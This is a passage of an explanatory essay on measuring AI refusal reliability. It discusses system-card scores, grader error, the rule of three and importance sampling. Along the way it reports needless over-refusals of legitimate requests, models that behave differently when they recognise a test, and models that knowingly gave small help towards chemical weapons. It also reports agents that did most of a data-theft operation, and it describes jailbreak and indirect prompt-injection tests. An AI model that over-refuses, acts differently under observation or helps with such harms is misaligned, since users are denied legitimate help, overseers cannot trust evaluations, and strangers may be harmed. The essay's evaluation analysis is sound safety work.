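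Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that some of the researchers used a platform that automatically sent any request Claude rejected to another AI model. If the second model answers, the first model's refusal may have prevented nothing. A developer's nines of reliability in refusing weapons requests therefore reduce expected harm only to the extent that equally capable models refuse too.

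### Agents that act

When an agent fails to refuse, it can carry out the harmful request itself, such as by copying a database or sending a fraudulent email. A failure is then more likely to lead to harm, because the user doesn't have to follow instructions and isn't held back by the lack of practical skill that limited novices in the laboratory.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login credentials, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, though people still chose the targets, and Anthropic says the cases in its report are not typical misuse. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but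 cutting off an attacker's access to Claude does not return stolen data.

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in conversation may refuse less reliably when it operates a computer. In tests that Anthropic reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more vulnerable to harmful misuse when using a screen interface, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Newer models have since replaced both, but the finding is a reason to measure agents' failure rates separately from those of chatbots.

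Agents also change the estimate for biological weapons. They can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own and let experts test many more designs, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Many novices in the 2025 trial failed at choosing DNA fragments, which is computer work that an agent might take over. The laboratory work would still need a person or a robot.

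### What an overall failure rate hides

The three cases differ in ways that no single failure rate can capture.

| | Suicidal crisis | Biological or chemical weapons | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Mainly the user, and the user's family | Strangers, possibly thousands | People and organisations that may never have used the model |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Not a death, though others may intervene earlier | Not the deaths, and nobody can take the knowledge back | Sometimes: backups can restore files, but stolen data stays stolen |
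| Is the same help available elsewhere? | Facts often are, but a months-long confidant is harder to replace | Partly, from publications and other models | Often, from other models and public hacking tools |

Whether the information is available elsewhere affects the middle term of the formula. A model adds little to expected harm by repeating a fact that anyone can look up. But much of the danger to a suicidal person may come from how the model responds, not from the facts it gives, so the availability of those facts online is a poor defence. For weapons and hacking, the added harm depends on whether the user could get equally capable and sustained help from another source.

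How much a company can do after a failure depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed. Someone who notices a suicidal conversation in time may still get help to the user, and an operator can cut off an agent halfway through a task. Fast detection is valuable in both cases, even though the model has failed. Detection is less useful once someone has a working method for making a weapon, though it can still help the police.

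An overall failure rate hides this because common requests dominate it. Suppose 4.3 million harmful requests arrive each day and 430 of them concern weapons of mass destruction. A model that helped with all 430 and refused the rest would still have four nines. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of request would expose the problem and let developers set stricter targets where the possible harm is greater.

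## How many nines do current models reach?

Current models mostly score between one and four nines on tests made up of harmful requests. The scores come from system cards, the technical reports developers publish when they release a model. Each score depends on the prompts, the grading and the instructions the model received, so the same model can reach one nine on one test and nearly four on another.

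Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has enough detail to separate these effects. Anthropic has since released a successor, on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Results for Claude Fable 5.1

The main test uses single prompts that ask for harmful help or clearly violate Anthropic's usage policy. They span 16 policy areas and seven languages (English, French, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin). A reply counts as harmless if it does not help with the requested harm, whether the model declines or steers the user towards something safe. A second set measures over-refusal, using only legitimate requests on sensitive subjects in the same areas and languages.

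Anthropic ran both sets through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model, with no system prompt. It also ran them with a near-final version of the system prompt from claude.ai, its own chat service. Production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring of conversations, were off both times. The scores therefore reflect only the model and its instructions, and a deployed service with working classifiers should do better.

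| Harmful prompts about | Harmless, API | Nines | Harmless, claude.ai | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policy areas | 94.67% | 1.3 | 99.53% | 2.3 |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 3.0 | 99.98% | 3.7 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 2.2 | 100% | No failures |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | 1.4 | 99.43% | 2.2 |
| Elections | 99.67% | 2.5 | 100% | No failures |

Failure rates vary widely by subject. Through the API, Fable 5.1 failed on about one in 19 harmful prompts overall but on only one in 1,000 prompts about child safety.

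Some of these figures rest on very few failures. The election test has 300 harmful prompts, which Anthropic based on patterns in real usage. A score of 99.67%, or about 2.5 nines, means that the model failed once, and the next possible score is 100%. A model with three nines would score 100% on this test about three times in four.

Anthropic gives no prompt count for the main set, but its error margins allow a rough estimate. For one failure in 300, the usual formula for a 95% margin gives 0.65 percentage points, and Anthropic reports 0.66. If Anthropic calculated its other margins the same way, the overall claude.ai score, with a margin of 0.08 points, is based on the equivalent of about 28,000 independent replies, and the API score, with a margin of 0.73 points, on only about 3,600. A model with five nines of reliability would usually have no failures even on 28,000 harmful prompts.

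The child-safety score on claude.ai, 99.98% with a margin of 0.05 points, is consistent with a single failure in slightly more than 4,000 replies. Two failures would have lowered the score to 3.3 nines, and none would have raised it to 100%, so the difference between 3.7 nines here and Claude Opus 5's perfect score on the same test doesn't mean much. The formula also gives a margin of zero whenever a model has no failures, which would explain why Anthropic prints its 100% scores without one, but those scores are no more certain than the others.

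### Strict grading

Fable 5.1 had the lowest overall API score of the five models in the card, below Opus 5's 96.34%. Most of the gap between these two models came from prompts about illegal drugs, and less of it came from disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 typically refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but described specific ways to make injecting safer.

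A needle exchange might give a drug user similar advice. Anthropic says that many of the failed replies discouraged drug use, and that it grades this test conservatively to see more kinds of possible failure. Some replies that count as failures would therefore do little harm, or even some good.

However, strict grading does not explain why the scores are so far from five nines. If half the failures on the API were actually harmless, the failure rate would drop from 5.33% to 2.67%, which adds only 0.3 of a nine. For the API to reach three nines, 98% of the replies graded as failures would have to be harmless. For claude.ai, 79% would have to be harmless to reach three nines, and 99.8% to reach five.

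The grader could also make the opposite mistake and pass replies that helped with harmful requests. This matters more at high scores. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 10,000 and the grader overlooks half of all failures. The measured score would be 4.3 nines instead of 4.0, and nobody would notice the error without rereading thousands of replies that had passed.

### What the system prompt changes

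A system prompt can give instructions for situations the model tends to handle badly, without changing the trained model. For example, Anthropic uses its claude.ai prompt to instruct Claude to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating. Before the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic also added instructions to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is.

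Such instructions can make a large difference. The rates below are for all policy areas.

| Model | Failure rate, API | Failure rate, claude.ai | Failures fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.5 |

Fable 5.1 gained just over one nine. It did worse than Opus 5 without the system prompt and much better with it, so which model is more reliable depends on the instructions they are given.

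The gain came with more over-refusal. Fable 5.1 refused none of the legitimate prompts without a system prompt, but on claude.ai it refused 0.34% of them, or about one in 300. The system prompt thus prevented 4.86 harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts and caused 0.34 needless refusals per 100 legitimate ones. At these rates, needless refusals will outnumber the harmful answers prevented if users send more than about 14 sensitive but legitimate requests for every harmful one, which seems likely for most services. The system prompt may still be worth using, since a needless refusal usually wastes a little of the user's time and a harmful answer can do much more damage.

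Even the 0% depends on which legitimate requests Anthropic chose. The same model declined 2.1% of prompts through the API in a separate test of political even-handedness, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts presenting opposing views. Mythos 5, an earlier model, declined 5.1%.

The system prompt may also help less in general than it did on these tests. Anthropic revised it to correct weaknesses its reviewers had found, and a prompt revised this way tends to work better on the kinds of request that led to the revision than on ones nobody has tried. In some cases the prompt made no measurable difference. For example, Sonnet 5's child-safety score was 99.95% through the API and 99.89% on claude.ai, a gap within the margin of error.

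Many people use Claude through another company's product, with a system prompt that the company wrote. Neither column of the table applies to these users. Anthropic encourages these companies to add their own safety instructions, but how reliably Claude refuses harmful requests in their products depends on what they write.

### Longer conversations

Models score much lower in multi-turn conversations. For these tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including their goals and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user in a conversation with the model being tested. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

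| Conversations about | Appropriate, API | Nines | Appropriate, claude.ai | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 84% (± 6) | 0.8 | 100% | No failures |
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 0.4 | 94% (± 7) | 1.2 |
| Elections | 90% (± 5) | 1.0 | 88% (± 6) | 0.9 |

Part of the drop comes from scoring whole conversations instead of single replies. If a conversation had ten turns and the model's failures were independent, an 84% pass rate would mean 98.3% of replies were fine, or 1.8 nines. That is still more than a nine below the single-prompt score for child safety, so the conversations are harder as well as longer. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

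The standard also differs, because a reply can be inappropriate without giving harmful help. In conversations about self-harm, reviewers objected when the model acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help, even though these replies also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. It would therefore be wrong to count all of the 40% of conversations that failed as refusal failures.

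Each subject has its own grading rules, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between subjects. For example, in its new test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), even partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure. The test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each.

The scores are imprecise because they come from so few conversations. A margin of error of 14 points at a score of 60% corresponds to roughly 50 conversations, and the child-safety margin to about 140. Fable 5.1 failed 16% of the time on child safety without the system prompt. Its perfect score with the prompt is good evidence that the prompt helps, but very weak evidence about how many nines the model has, since one failure in 140 conversations would have put it at 2.1 nines.

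### OpenAI's harder prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, describes a set of tests called the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built them from difficult examples in real ChatGPT traffic, concentrating on cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Its older tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that recent models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The card states that error rates on the new benchmarks do not represent average traffic. As with the Anthropic tests, system-level safeguards were off.

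OpenAI measures the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions violated OpenAI's policies. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all its safety tests and refused fewer harmless requests. Other test sets cover teenagers, agents that can take actions, and conversations that reveal the user's intent only when read as a whole.

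OpenAI also tests models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of its cybersecurity jailbreaks (1.1 nines) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (0.4 nines). Scores on these deliberate attacks should be far lower than a model's score on ordinary harmful requests.

The two highest figures in the card's robustness section measure whether Astra follows instructions from the right source, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The first test covers indirect prompt injection, in which an agent working on a legitimate task reads someone else's text, such as a web page, containing planted instructions to do something the user never asked for. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, an increase from 1.4 to 2.7 nines. In the second test, a user tries to override instructions from the developer or operator, which rank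 higher than the user's. Astra scored 99.99%, about four nines.

Both tests measure whose instructions the model follows. A customer-service bot told to discuss only the company's products might fail the second test by giving a user a soup recipe. And a model could resist every planted instruction yet help any user who openly asked for something dangerous. The 99.99% is therefore not evidence that Astra refuses harmful requests with four nines, although both kinds of failure can do serious harm.

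Rounding also makes scores imprecise at this level. A score that rounds to 99.99% could come from a failure rate anywhere between 0.005% and 0.015%, or 4.3 to 3.8 nines. To report five nines, a developer has to publish the percentage to at least three decimal places, or the number of failures.

### Why the scores don't rank the models

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on harmful prompts in 16 policy areas, and OpenAI's Astra scored 91.5% on cybersecurity prompts designed to defeat refusals. Because the tests differ, Fable's higher score doesn't show that it is safer. The companies also write their own policies and use their own graders, so a reply about safer injection that fails under Anthropic's rules might pass under OpenAI's.

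Choosing prompts by difficulty creates another problem, because a prompt that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Suppose two models each fail on 100 prompts from the same large pool, with no overlap. They are equally reliable on that pool, but a test made of the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second 100%. OpenAI says that lower scores for the older models in its jailbreak results are expected because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. Some of Astra's apparent improvement may come from this choice of prompts, and a test made from old failures can miss new weaknesses. As a partial remedy, OpenAI took half the prompts in each jailbreak test from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

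Scores from one company's successive cards are also hard to compare. Anthropic replaced its influence-operations test for Fable 5.1, and says results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates its tests. OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. If a score falls from 99% to 95% between cards, the model may have become worse or the test may have become harder.

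Comparisons within one card are better because the company has usually rerun the older models, but they are still not perfectly matched. For example, Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, while Anthropic's scores for models with optional reasoning combine results with and without it. Ranking models from different companies requires giving them all the same prompts under the same conditions and applying one grading standard, as *UniSAFE* did for models that handle images. Outsiders can use the cards themselves to compare how openly companies report. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this for cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, without evaluating the models.

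Retiring easy tests also affects the range of published scores. Once models score about 99.9% on a test, developers can learn little more from it about what to fix, so they look for harder prompts. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests for this reason. Models could therefore improve for years while the scores in their system cards stayed between one and four nines.

### From test prompts to ordinary traffic

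A test on unusually hard prompts understates how reliably a model refuses the harmful requests people actually send, and a test on easy ones overstates it. If a model fails on 5% of hard harmful requests and 0.01% of easy ones, its failure rate on real requests lies between those figures, and the size of each test's error depends on how many real requests are hard.

| Hard share of harmful requests | Failures per million harmful requests | Nines |
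|---|---|---|
| 0% (an easy test) | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 599 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 5,090 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 25,050 | 1.6 |
| 100% (a hard test) | 50,000 | 1.3 |

Two companies could test this model and truthfully report 1.3 nines from a hard test and 4.0 from an easy one. If 1% of real harmful requests are hard, the first score is 1.9 nines too low and the second is 0.8 too high. To convert a test score into a failure rate for real traffic, a developer needs to know what share of real harmful requests are hard and how that share varies between subjects.

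Test prompts differ from real use in more than difficulty. Fable 5.1's overall score combines results from seven languages, and the mix on a real service will be different. The seven don't include Swahili or Zulu, the languages in which *HealMed* found most of GPT-4o's refusals of medical questions, so the score doesn't measure how Fable 5.1 behaves in them. Real users also upload files, return to old conversations and ask for things that no policy expert thought to include in the test.

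Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic looks for this in its automated audits of model behaviour, using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, contained evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2 the figure was 43%. The audits are separate from the refusal tests, so these percentages do not apply directly to those tests.

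cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The obvious worry is that a model refuses more carefully when it suspects a test, which would make the published scores too high. The opposite is possible as well: a model that thinks a request is fictional might see no harm in answering it. At a score of two nines, a small effect of either kind would hardly show. At five nines it could dominate, because a model that behaved differently in just one real conversation out of 1,000 could have a hundred times as many failures as its test score implied.

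Developers can check some of this against real use. OpenAI says it continues to monitor the categories in its Production Benchmarks after launch. Rates from that monitoring, along with the number of harmful requests used to calculate them, would be much better evidence of how many nines Astra has in practice than any score on prompts OpenAI chose because they were hard.

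## How can a failure rate of one in 100,000 be measured?

With the claude.ai system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave no harmful answers to the 300 prompts in Anthropic's election test. Its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1%. This limit comes from the rule of three, which also shows how many prompts a test needs before zero failures can support a claim of five nines.

### The rule of three

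As before, a model that fails independently on each request with probability p gets through n requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, one looks for the p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

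p ≈ 3 ÷ n

At any higher failure rate, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which comes to 0.99% for 300 prompts.

A claim of three nines therefore needs about 3,000 requests without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula), and a claim of five nines needs about 300,000 (299,572). The requests must also be independent. A developer who makes 300,000 prompts by rewording 3,000 originals learns less than they would from 300,000 independent prompts, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

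The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and warns that the rule can make these effects look more common than they are. Similarly, a test of 300 prompts with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 1% or one in a billion.

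A model that just meets five nines, failing one request in 100,000, has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300,000 requests that allows no failures. A model that fails half as often has a 22% chance. Allowing some failures makes good models more likely to pass but requires a longer test.

| Failures allowed | Requests needed to show five nines | Chance that a model with one failure in 200,000 passes |
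|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 57% |
| 10 | 1.7 million | 77% |

The developer has to choose a row before starting the test. A developer who plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test until the result passes gets several chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### When a test finds failures

If a test does find failures, one needs to know how far the measured rate may be from the true one. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, answers this without approximation. For x failures in n requests, the 95% interval runs between two rates:

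- The lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have a 2.5% chance.
- The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, write these limits as Beta(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and Beta(0.975; x + 1, n − x), where Beta is the quantile function of the beta distribution, which most statistics software can compute. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7 ÷ n. The upper limit is higher than the one from the rule of three because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side.

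| Result | Failures per 100,000 | 95% interval | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 300 | 333 | 8.4 to 1,840 | 4.1 to 1.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 6.6 to 4.3 |
| 10 in 1 million | 1 | 0.48 to 1.8 | 5.3 to 4.7 |
| 100 in 10 million | 1 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 5.1 to 4.9 |

The first row is Fable 5.1's election score without a system prompt. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.1 nines.

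The more common formula for a margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), works badly for rare failures. McGrath and Burke calculated that with 600 trials and a true rate of one in 10,000, the resulting interval contains the true rate only 5.8% of the time. This happens because 94% of such tests find no failures, and the formula then gives a margin of zero.

They also recommend setting the margin of error as a fraction of the rate itself. A margin of one percentage point may be fine for a rate of 40%, but it is useless for a rate of 0.001%. The number of trials needed for a relative margin r, at 95% confidence, is

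n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (r² × p)

Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 50% takes 1.5 million trials, to within 10% takes 38 million, and to within 5% takes 150 million. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* gives a lower figure of ten million for 10% because it uses the standard error, which is a looser measure. After ten million trials, the estimate has about a 68% chance of being within 10% of the true rate. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures found. A test that finds 100 failures has a standard error of about 10%, whether it ran 100,000 trials or ten million.

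A company can generate ten million replies more easily than it can check them. At one minute per reply, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and reading the replies in that time would have required more than 400 full-time readers.

### What safety engineers concluded

Engineers who build flight-control software face a much harder version of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system at that limit runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

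They also showed that extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't help much. In one program they analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs by testing would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reported similar diminishing returns for a command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much total test time increased its average time between failures less than fourfold.

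Another idea is to measure several components separately and multiply their failure rates. This works only if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that failures coincide rarely enough to meet an extreme target would take as much testing as measuring the whole system.

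These results do not rule out measuring five nines for a language model. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about one in 360 trillion of them, which is 14.6 nines per input. Five nines per harmful request is more than three billion times looser. A developer can also send a model thousands of requests in parallel instead of waiting for them to arrive. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. In their example, a system receives one input a month, but each input takes a tenth of a second to test, so testing against the same one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. Their pessimism applies more to the gravest requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction. If a developer wanted nine nines there, it would need three billion trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

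Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derived the chance that a system with n clean trials gets through the next t as well:

chance of no failure = n ÷ (n + t)

A model that has handled 300,000 harmful requests safely therefore has a 50% chance of handling the next 300,000 safely, and a 23% chance of handling the next million. If it received the 4.3 million harmful requests a day assumed earlier for ChatGPT, it would have a 6.5% chance of getting through the first day without a failure. This calculation also assumes that the test requests are representative of real ones.

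A developer might argue that its new model probably meets the target because all its earlier models did. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas puts the chance of success after k successes in k attempts at (k + 1) ÷ (k + 2), which is 90% when k is eight. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that somebody verified the earlier successes, each of which would have needed its own very large test.

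Retraining also makes earlier test results harder to rely on. If a model fails on request 250,000 and the developer retrains it to fix the problem, the 249,999 clean results came from the old model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by an unknown amount, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can restore confidence. Some of the old evidence may still be relevant to the new model, but nobody can say exactly how much.

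Other researchers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two denied this and said that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They added that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts remained about the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct (for refusals, this is the grader).

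### The grader needs nines too

Suppose a grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The table shows what the grader would report for models of different reliability after a million harmful requests.

| True nines | Real failures | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Measured nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% | 3.0 |
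| 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

The grader can't distinguish the last three models because chance alone would make the number of false flags vary by about 60 in either direction, far more than the nine failures that separate five nines from six. Running more test requests would only give a more precise measurement of the grader's own error. If a model has five nines, the grader must wrongly flag no more than one harmless answer in 100,000 for even half its flags to be correct.

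Subtracting the expected number of false flags still leaves too much uncertainty to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000. If the developer checks the grader on 100,000 harmless answers and finds 100 false flags, the true rate of false flags could plausibly be between about 80 and 120 per 100,000. The margin of error in either direction is about 20 times the failure rate the developer wants to measure.

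A better approach is to have people recheck every flagged answer. About 1,010 flags at one minute each would take 17 hours. But the reviewers must also be very accurate, since upholding 1% of the false flags would add ten failures and double the measured rate. The clinicians who rated mental health responses for OpenAI disagreed far too often to meet that standard.

Rechecking flagged answers also cannot reveal harmful answers that the grader missed. If the grader missed five of the ten failures, they would be among roughly 999,000 unflagged answers, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any. Developers can instead mix known harmful answers into the test and count how many the grader catches. This works only if the planted answers are as hard to recognise as real failures.

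Even tests with clear right answers contain many errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen popular tests of mathematics, logic, reading and other skills. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On eight of the fourteen tests for which they could compare results before and after cleaning, bad questions or wrong answer keys caused at least three-quarters of the models' apparent errors.

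GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Removing 26 of 300 questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2. Real failures remained, and none of the 24 models, the newest from early 2025, answered all of the other 274 questions correctly. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of reliability, since the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.1% for 274 questions.

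Vendrow and colleagues call their count of bad questions a lower bound, because they would have missed any question on which every model agreed with a wrong answer key. Careful human reviewers also make mistakes. The team compared 100 of its corrected labels with an earlier project's and found one disagreement, in which the earlier project's expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Judging whether an answer is harmful is less clear-cut than checking arithmetic, so errors are probably at least as common in refusal tests.

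### Testing where failures are likely

Removing the bad questions also exposed patterns in the remaining errors. For instance, Vendrow and colleagues found that when a question asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. If failures cluster like this, a tester can find them much faster by focusing on the kinds of input that cause them.

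Importance sampling does this without distorting the overall estimate. Pollsters use the same idea when they interview extra members of a small group and then give each of them less weight in the national result. In general,

weight = how often the input occurs normally ÷ how often the tester samples it

Suppose 1% of harmful requests are hard and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them, but never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so a million requests in their normal proportions would produce about ten failures. If the tester draws half the requests from the hard group, the same million produce about 500 failures. The tester weights each failure by 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, so together they count as ten, and the estimate is still one in 100,000. The extra failures reduce the standard error from 32% of the estimate to 4.5%. The tester could reach a standard error of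 10% with 200,000 requests instead of ten million.

The tester still has to include some easy requests. Otherwise, the estimate would leave out any failures among them, and the tester could not detect the omission from the results.

### The cross-entropy method

Testers usually don't know in advance which inputs are hard. The cross-entropy method uses failures to identify them, and Kim and colleagues applied it to language models. They turned nine GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, each with roughly 100,000 versions. One template asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls and the fraction of those that are blue. A formula gives the right answer to every version, which avoids most of the grading problems described above.

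The method works as follows:

1. Give every possible value in a slot the same chance of being chosen.
2. Draw a batch of problems, put them to the model and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. For each slot, calculate how often each value appears among the wrong answers, using the weights above to correct for any uneven sampling.
4. Move the sampling chances a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. Then return to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
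5. Mix the resulting distribution with the original one, so that every problem can still come up. If the original makes up 10% of the mixture, no failure can have a weight above ten.
6. Draw a final sample from the mixture and calculate the weighted failure rate.

The three models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers chose small models to save computing costs. Each model answered each problem several times, and a problem counted as a failure if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

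Failures were concentrated on particular inputs. In the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 that could fill the slot. In a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio had one cup of water, which led the model to make a needless unit conversion. In a template about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the field's area was 35.

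Across the 17 combinations of model and template with enough failures to study, the cross-entropy method needed a median of about 4.6 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate. That median is for the largest number of votes, with 10% of the original distribution in the mixture. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit template. For Gemini on another template, there was no reduction.

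The savings also depended on the number of answers in each vote. For the fruit template, the saving was a factor of 156 with 16 answers per problem, 2.75 with eight and 1.06 with four. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently, which are easier to locate. Because of the voting, each "sample" in these figures stands for up to 24 answers from the model.

With 16 votes on a template about the length of a fish, gpt-oss failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen on 0.0614%. Both models were more than 99.9% reliable (3.6 and 3.2 nines), but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often. A typical test of 1,000 problems would probably have found no failures in either model. The ranking varies by template. Gemini came between the two on the fish template but was the most reliable of the three on a template about rolling dice, where Qwen failed on 7.2% of problems.

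Despite the paper's title, none of the failure rates it estimated with this method reached five nines. The lowest was 0.017%, or 3.8 nines. The method can't produce an estimate without failures, so for models that had none, Kim and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson interval. They reported an upper limit of 0.00053%, or 5.3 nines, which is the limit at 99% confidence after a million trials with no failures. Those trials reused stored answers, so they contain less information than a million new ones would.

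### Would the method work for refusals?

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tested arithmetic, not refusals, but it calls for extending the approach to safety. It notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking complied with policy 99.9441% of the time on OpenAI's internal safety tests, which would still mean more than 500 failures per million queries. Ordinary sampling would need about 180,000 requests to measure that failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

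Fable 5.1's results give some reason to expect refusal failures to cluster as well. It failed about 50 times as often on harmful prompts overall as on those about child safety. A tester could build templates with slots for the subject, the language, the user's stated purpose and the length of the conversation, and use the method to find the values that cause failures.

Importance sampling would also make human review more productive. In the example with 500 failures, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false flags. A third of all flags would be real failures, compared with 1% without importance sampling. The false flags would still distort the estimate until people removed them.

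Other parts of the method work less well for harmful requests. The list of possible school problems is complete by design, but nobody can list every harmful request, so the estimate misses failures on requests that the templates can't generate. The weights also depend on how common each kind of request is in real use, which developers can estimate only roughly. If hard requests were 2% of the total instead of 1%, the failure rate in the earlier example would double.

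Another problem is that the largest savings came from tests that took a majority vote of 16 answers. A person who sends a harmful request gets only one answer, and one bad answer can be enough to do harm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective on single answers, where failures are more random.

The cross-entropy method also needs some failures to learn from. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a first batch of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A developer could start with requests that earlier models failed to refuse or, like Angell and colleagues, sample from less safe versions of the model. The method is promising for finding weak spots at three or four nines, but nobody has yet shown that it can verify a five-nines refusal rate.

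### Proven lower bounds for a single request

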